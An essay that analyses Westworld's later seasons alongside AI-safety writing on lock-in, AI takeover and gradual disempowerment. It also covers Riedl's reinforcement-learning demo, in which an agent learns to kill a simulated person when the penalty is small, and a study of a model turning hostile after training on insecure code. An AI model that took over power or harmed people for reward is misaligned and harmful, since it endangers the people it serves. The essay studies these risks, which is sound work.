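Hale had good reason to expect something like this. In the park 23 years earlier, Maeve turned off her own hearing and pushed the transmitter to full power, which left the host William clutching his head and threw Hale to the floor. Evidently, anyone at the controls could use the sound against the transmitter's owner. Hale then built the tower around a much larger version of the same device.

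Separate towers would have made Hale more likely to lose a region but far less likely to lose them all. Suppose ten regions each had their own tower and operator, and each operator independently had a one in ten chance of turning murderous. The chance of losing at least one region would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, but the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion. With a single tower and operator, the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten.

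The series is vague about how one broadcast in New York reaches everybody. A commenter on SelfAwarePatterns' *Westworld and the dangers of artificial people*, a blog post about the season, doubted that the same thing would happen in Africa, Asia and Australia alike. Hale uses the tower to send a message to hosts worldwide, so its signal can reach that far, but viewers see very little of the world outside America.

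### Could Hale's rule have lasted?

Writers on the long-term future use the term "lock-in", which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* defines as the point at which a distribution of power, a set of values or an institution becomes effectively permanent. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future.

The usual objection to the idea is that nothing in history has been permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) answers that history has kept changing for particular reasons that advanced AI could remove. Rulers die and can't fix the values of the next generation. Rivals attack them, their subjects rebel, and new inventions upset their plans. A ruler who never aged, designed their subjects and had no rivals would face few of these difficulties. In the essay's hypothetical example, Stalin makes enough copies of himself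 to fill the Politburo, the police and the army.

Hale comes very close to this. Hosts don't age, no state is left to oppose her, and the parasite shapes people from childhood. The host William tells Maeve that every other host, himself included, is now a version of Hale. If he means it literally, his own case is the best argument against relying on copies, because he has enough of the human William in him to want something else.

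Hale doesn't fully secure her subjects' loyalty. The essay expects that people under such a dictatorship would support it because the ruler had designed them to, and that a ruler who was certain of their support wouldn't need to watch them. Hale still needs drones and hunting parties. She also neglects a precaution that her technology allows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests that a regime could save a perfectly loyal AI and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. Hale once boasted that she could always rebuild William, but when he starts to fail her, she scolds him and leaves him in his job. Replacing him would have helped only until the new copy also met an outlier.

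A regime could become permanent by repeatedly extending its hold on power. If it can hold power for 10 years, it may use them to secure another 20, and then another 40. *Persistent Path-Dependence* calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the regime lasts forever depends on how its risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years because each is twice as long as the last. Its chance of survival still falls towards zero as more periods pass. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%.

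Hale's rule over the cities wasn't locked in, even before William picked up his gun. Her risk of losing control was rising as more people became immune and more hosts died, and in the end she chose to close the cities herself. Her plan to store humanity might have come closer to lock-in. *Beyond Existential Risk* says that a future in which AI takes all power but preserves our species, much as people conserve giant pandas, would be an existential catastrophe.

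Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, whose definition of lock-in Forethought adopts, say that a feature of the world is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. The feature doesn't have to be what anyone wanted, and the regime that caused it doesn't have to survive. Bernard spends years in the Sublime simulating possible futures, and in all of them both humans and hosts die out in the real world. If his simulations are right, Hale's conquest locked in extinction, even though it didn't lock in her own rule.

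### A conquest that took a generation

Hale intended her victory over humans, used force to win it, and had to suppress people who knew they were fighting a war. This distinguishes it from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because institutions stop needing them. Her victory took more than twenty years, but Joy called a generation "incredibly fast" for a takeover.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes a loss of control that also leads to lock-in, but with no enemy like Hale to overthrow. Governments spend their money on the latest crisis, so economists who could forecast the next one leave, and within decades the institutions can no longer make long-term plans independently of political demand. Meanwhile, the AI systems still pursue the values people wrote into them in 2026, although people's moral views have changed.

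SelfAwarePatterns describes a slow danger closer to the series' premise, in which the hosts work exactly as designed. People surrounded by attractive companions who always laugh at their jokes might lose interest in one another, and children raised by hosts might never learn to deal with real people. In the comments, the blogger expects many in the first generation to resist, but fewer in each later one. One reader, who had recently begun living alone, thought AI might replace friends but was less sure about family. Hale needs a parasite because she wants immediate obedience from everybody, but hosts that simply pleased people might get much of the same result with people's consent.

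### Dolores's last game

Drone hosts revive Hale, and she finds a message that Bernard recorded before William shot him. She follows William to the Hoover Dam, which houses the servers that run the Sublime, and kills him with a gun Bernard had hidden there. Then she uploads Dolores to the Sublime and destroys her own control unit.

According to TV Insider's *‘Westworld’ Delivers an Emotional, Mostly Satisfying Season 4 Finale (RECAP)*, Dolores expects humanity to go extinct outside the Sublime and plans "one final test" of whether it can break its cycle of violence. Times Square turns into the old park around her. Den of Geek's *Westworld Season 4 Ending Explained* calls this the most complete ending of any season, while Meinecke finds the series slightly unfinished and its ending "bleakly ambiguous". Both judgments are fair, since the real-world story is more or less over but the test has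 only just begun.

Viewers never learn what would count as passing the test, and it is unclear who would be taking it. Dolores tells Teddy she will remember humanity. If she rebuilds people from memory, she will be testing her own idea of them, much as the Forge tested copies it had fitted to old recordings. Screen Rant's *Westworld season 4 ending explained* adds that nobody explains how passing the test inside the Sublime could bring humans back outside it.

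Dolores chose to hold the test in Westworld, which Delos built so that people could be violent without consequences. She had seen more of that violence than almost anyone. People who behaved well there would probably behave well anywhere, but if they behaved badly, the park might be the cause.

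## What the makers, AI researchers and scholars have said about the series

Jonathan Nolan doesn't expect real AI to develop as it does in *Westworld*. He called the series "a flight of fancy, and a parable" in an interview during season two for WBUR's *The Popularity Of 'Westworld' Points To Our Anxiety About AI* (2018). He was more worried about the algorithms behind social media. He described them as a "dress rehearsal" for AI, and said people had failed it badly.

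### What Nolan and Joy fear

In the same interview, Lisa Joy said she was more afraid of an intelligence without a body than of human-looking machines, because people would hand it their data as if that had no consequences. Rehoboam, which appeared on screen two years later, fits this description fairly well. She also warned against assuming that people can always control what they create, which is the mistake the supervisors make in Crichton's film.

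A month later, Nolan and Joy spoke at E3, a video game trade fair. *Westworld creator on the future of AI* reports Nolan's complaint that data, which has "no fucking conscience", was starting to take control of people's lives. He said that people should fear "artificial stupidity" more than artificial intelligence. He also wanted more talk of "artificial morality", so by "artificial stupidity" he seems to have meant systems that steer people without any sense of right or wrong. Joy thought people were easy to hack psychologically, and that information gathered in bulk could be used to set groups against each other.

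Before *Westworld*, Nolan had already written about an AI that forecasts what people will do. Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan's 'Person of Interest' predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025) traces the idea to the phone surveillance system in *The Dark Knight*, a Batman film he co-wrote. He developed it into *Person of Interest*, a crime series that ran on CBS from 2011 to 2016. In that series, a billionaire builds a machine for the government to stop terrorist attacks, then secretly uses its forecasts to save ordinary people whose deaths the government considers irrelevant. In *Westworld*, Rehoboam's owners instead use its forecast of Caleb's early death to limit his opportunities.

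Before season three, Nolan said its outside world was an extension of the present, Gizmodo Australia reported. Crow (2019) quotes him joking that "when we started, Westworld was a dystopia", suggesting that reality had since become worse than the show.

Joy's concerns grew more urgent after the series ended. When ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot appeared, she wrote "Welcome to Westworld!" on Twitter. In *The Joy of sci-fi* (Pickard, 2023), she said that superintelligence was about to spread through the world and that people had to work out how to control it and make laws for it. But she still thought an AI could affect whole nations without being very powerful, because it only has to understand people's "core drives" and play to them. In the series, Delos's staff also speak of a host's "drives".

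Nolan's fears have changed less. In 2024 he told an audience at the Sundance Film Festival that AI could take away whole categories of jobs, and that its manipulation of public opinion would be "a disaster", according to Ornelas (2024) in *Science vs. Fiction*. He added that he wasn't afraid of Evan Rachel Wood, who plays Dolores, as a robot. In 2014 he had said he was fairly confident that artificial general intelligence would emerge within ten years, and by 2025 he was telling Semafor that another sentient species was emerging "right now". He had earlier called the series a flight of fancy, which is consistent with these statements if he expected clever software soon and convincing androids much later.

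### A simulated host that remembers

Mark Riedl, the AI researcher who told Conn that a machine with surviving memories might act against the people who had hurt it, also built a small simulation of the problem. He describes it in *Westworld Background*, which he wrote after watching only the first episode. His simulated robot, or agent, moves around a grid of ten open squares and learns by trial and error. It earns 10 points for every step it spends on the square where it is supposed to work and loses 1 point for every step elsewhere. A simulated person also walks around the grid. If he and the agent stay on the same square, he hurts the agent and it loses 20 points. The agent can move, or it can smash whatever is on its square, which kills the person if he is there.

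Riedl tried different penalties for every step that the person was dead.

| Penalty per step after the death | What the agent learns to do | Total over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | Step aside when the person arrives, then return | 4,428 |
| 1 point | Kill the person and keep working | 4,485 |
| No penalty | Kill the person and keep working | 4,978 |

The totals show where the agent's behaviour switches. The person takes ten steps to go round the grid, so he reaches the work square 50 times in 500 steps. Stepping aside costs the agent 11 points each time, made up of the 10 it would have earned and the 1-point penalty, or 550 points altogether. If it kills the person on his first visit, it avoids that cost but pays the penalty for the remaining 493 steps. Killing therefore earns more whenever the penalty is below

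550 ÷ 493 ≈ 1.1 points per step.

Riedl found that the agent steps aside when the penalty is 2 or more. A designer who set the penalty at 1 might well have believed the person was protected.

He then added what he called "reverie mode". He first trained the agent with a harmless person, so it never learned to step aside, then let the person start hurting it. The agent's total fell from 5,000 points to about 3,550. The program then replayed the agent's stored memories and used them to revise its estimate of how good each action was. In many runs the agent learned to step aside and recovered to about 4,450 points. In some runs it killed the person and finished with about minus 50,000, even though the penalty for a death was back at 100.

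These deaths happened because the agent could revise its estimates only for actions it remembered taking. Suppose an untried action has an estimate of 0, and the bad memories lower the estimates of all the familiar actions to −5. The untried action now has the highest estimate. If that action is smashing and the person is on the same square, he dies. The agent kills because it has never learned what smashing does. It is not planning against an abuser, which is the danger Riedl described to Conn, or picking out those who once killed it, as Walter does with other hosts.

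Riedl concluded that it is quite hard to make such an agent kill, and that good training makes a difference. If people might abuse a robot later, its designers should include abuse in its training so it learns to get away. He also found the premise of the series far-fetched, because he could hardly imagine engineers failing to erase a memory properly, or a robot recovering what they had erased. The finale, which he hadn't seen, makes the premise easier to believe, because the park's director wants the robots to recover their memories and writes the update that helps them do it.

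### Could anyone control machines like the hosts?

The philosopher David Chalmers asked Conn whether something as complex and brain-like as a host would be "so easily controllable". He gave no argument for this doubt. Season one suggests that a host's complexity hinders the people who inspect it more than the person who commands it. Nobody fully understands how Bernard's mind works, but Ford can still stop him through a back door.

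In Nautilus' *Westworld Is Strikingly Real* (2016), Simon Stringer, who directed a centre for theoretical neuroscience and AI at Oxford, said it was hard to tell whether engineers could strictly limit machines that remember and rewrite their own programs. Researchers like him were aiming for machines with real autonomy, he said, and such machines would be unpredictable. He thought the AI of 2016 posed no threat because it didn't understand the world.

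Stringer called building a chatbot that could pass for human "a dead end" and recommended simulating mice and rats first, but AI has since become useful to the public through chatbots. The AI experts interviewed for Business Insider's *11 gripping questions raised by 'Westworld'* were fairly certain that future machines would do exactly what people programmed them to do, a common view at the time. But Betley and colleagues' model became hostile after training on insecure code, though nobody had programmed it to.

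In *Analyzing Westworld*, the software engineer Mike Hearn compares the series with AI research from around 2016, including work on understanding stories and forming memories. He points out that professional writers do most of the hosts' programming by writing backstories for them. Language models have since made this comparison stronger, because people now routinely set up a chatbot character by describing it in ordinary sentences. But Hearn also quotes Ford telling Teddy that nobody ever bothered to write him a backstory, only "a formless guilt", so some hosts evidently function with very little backstory.

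The roboticist Robin Murphy agreed with the series about memory, telling Science Friday's *Consciousness at the Center of Westworld's Maze* that realistic AI is impossible without it because two speakers need shared knowledge of how the world works. If she is right, Delos can't make its hosts safe by removing all their memories, because they could no longer hold convincing conversations with guests.

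### Has the series influenced AI research?

Semafor makes the boldest claim, that some AI labs have based new techniques on the reveries, the gestures that lead hosts back to their erased memories. This is plausible because AI companies are now very interested in memory.

The evidence for this claim is Nolan's word. He told Semafor that he had spoken directly to people in the field who are "basing some of their ideas on the reveries", and that he didn't know whether to feel alarmed or flattered. Neither he nor Semafor names a researcher, a lab or a working method. Semafor also put the claim more strongly than Nolan did. He spoke of ideas, but Semafor's article described them as techniques, and Albergotti (2025), introducing the interview in Semafor's technology newsletter, wrote that researchers "are using fictional techniques" from the series.

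Nolan may be reporting his conversations accurately but overestimating his influence, because people who meet the writer of a favourite series may give it too much credit. The basic idea was also available elsewhere. Riedl notes that experience replay, a technique in which an agent learns again from stored records of what it did, had already helped a program learn to play Atari games. Design notes from a named researcher that mention the reveries would be much better evidence.

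Riedl's program is a documented use of an idea from the series, since he published the code and explained where "reverie mode" came from. But he wrote it to teach readers about reinforcement learning, and an agent on ten squares is weak evidence about what AI companies build.

People have more often used the series as a familiar example. The Future of Life Institute used the park to explain why safety systems need backups. Amy Webb, a futurist who moderated the *Westworld* panel at Comic-Con in 2019, used the series to discuss AI systems that build other AI systems. According to NYU Stern's *Professor Amy Webb is featured in a story about the Westworld panel* (2019), her real-world example was AutoML, a Google program that could design smaller programs for particular tasks. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly Why All Developers Should Watch Westworld* (2018) recommended the series to people who build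 AI. *The Westworld Blunder*, an essay on why AI shouldn't suffer even if it acts as though it does, names a mistake after the series. Hsu (2017), in *No 'Westworld' Can Contain the Real Rise of AI*, thought the example misleading and called the series escapist fiction compared with the real concerns about AI.

Other links are only resemblances, such as the one Albergotti sees between the hosts' awakening and the discovery that adding a little computer code to a language model's training data improves it at unrelated tasks. In both cases a small change has wide effects, but the code gives the model new material to learn from, while the reveries give hosts access to memories they already had.

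The series also attracted interest from well-known people in the industry. Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, attended the premiere in San Francisco. Elon Musk appeared at a session about the series at the 2018 South by Southwest festival. *Our Last Innovation?* (Preliasco, 2018) quotes him saying at the same festival that AI "scares the hell out of me". Their attendance doesn't show that the series influenced their views, and Musk was afraid of AI anyway. Ideas had also passed from the industry to Nolan, who consulted Musk and the DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman while making *Person of Interest*. If his later work resembles their research, he may have learned it from them.

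The series' effect on ordinary viewers would be just as easy to overestimate. If fans turned out to fear AI more than other people do, the series might have caused that fear, or people who already feared AI might have been more likely to watch. To tell which, a researcher would have to show episodes to a randomly chosen half of a group and compare the two halves' opinions, preferably some months later.

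### A shrinking audience

On first broadcast, far fewer people watched the episodes about Rehoboam and the human loops than watched those about the original park. Season one averaged about 1.8 million American viewers on the night of broadcast. *HBO shockingly cancels Westworld giving little chance for a conclusion* gives averages of 1.6 million for season two, 0.8 million for season three and 0.3 million for season four.

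These broadcast figures exaggerate the decline because many viewers had moved to streaming. Looper's *Why HBO Made The Surprising Move To Cancel Westworld* cites The Hollywood Reporter's totals of around 12 million viewers for season one, in which hosts live on loops, and 4 million for season four, in which humans do. The total audience fell by two-thirds, while the broadcast audience fell by five-sixths.

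The experts Riedl, Chalmers, Stringer and Hearn were all responding to season one, so they discussed robots, memory and revolt. None of them commented on a machine that allocates jobs, which is closer to what Nolan and Joy say they fear.

Reviewers disagreed about season three. The Arts Desk's *Westworld, Season 3, Sky Atlantic review* called it a "cyberpunk triumph", with a story simpler than before but still intricate. ComicBookMovie's report on the cancellation says that many viewers found season three convoluted and confusing, and that season four was something of a recovery. But one self-described fan on Rotten Tomatoes called season four "a rather incomprehensible mess", with great moments but too little to connect them.

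The confusion that drew complaints makes the series' ideas harder to judge, as well as making it less entertaining. To judge Serac's argument, a viewer needs to know what makes someone an outlier and how long humanity would last without Rehoboam. The series is vague about what makes someone an outlier, and careful recappers disagreed about how long humanity would last. Season one also hid information, but its finale explained most of what viewers needed to know to understand the reveries.

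WUSF (2022) reports that the budget had passed $100 million while the ratings plummeted. In The News International's *An interview with Jonathan Nolan* (2024), Nolan said that if the lesson was to "ease back on complexity or weirdness", he didn't want to learn it.
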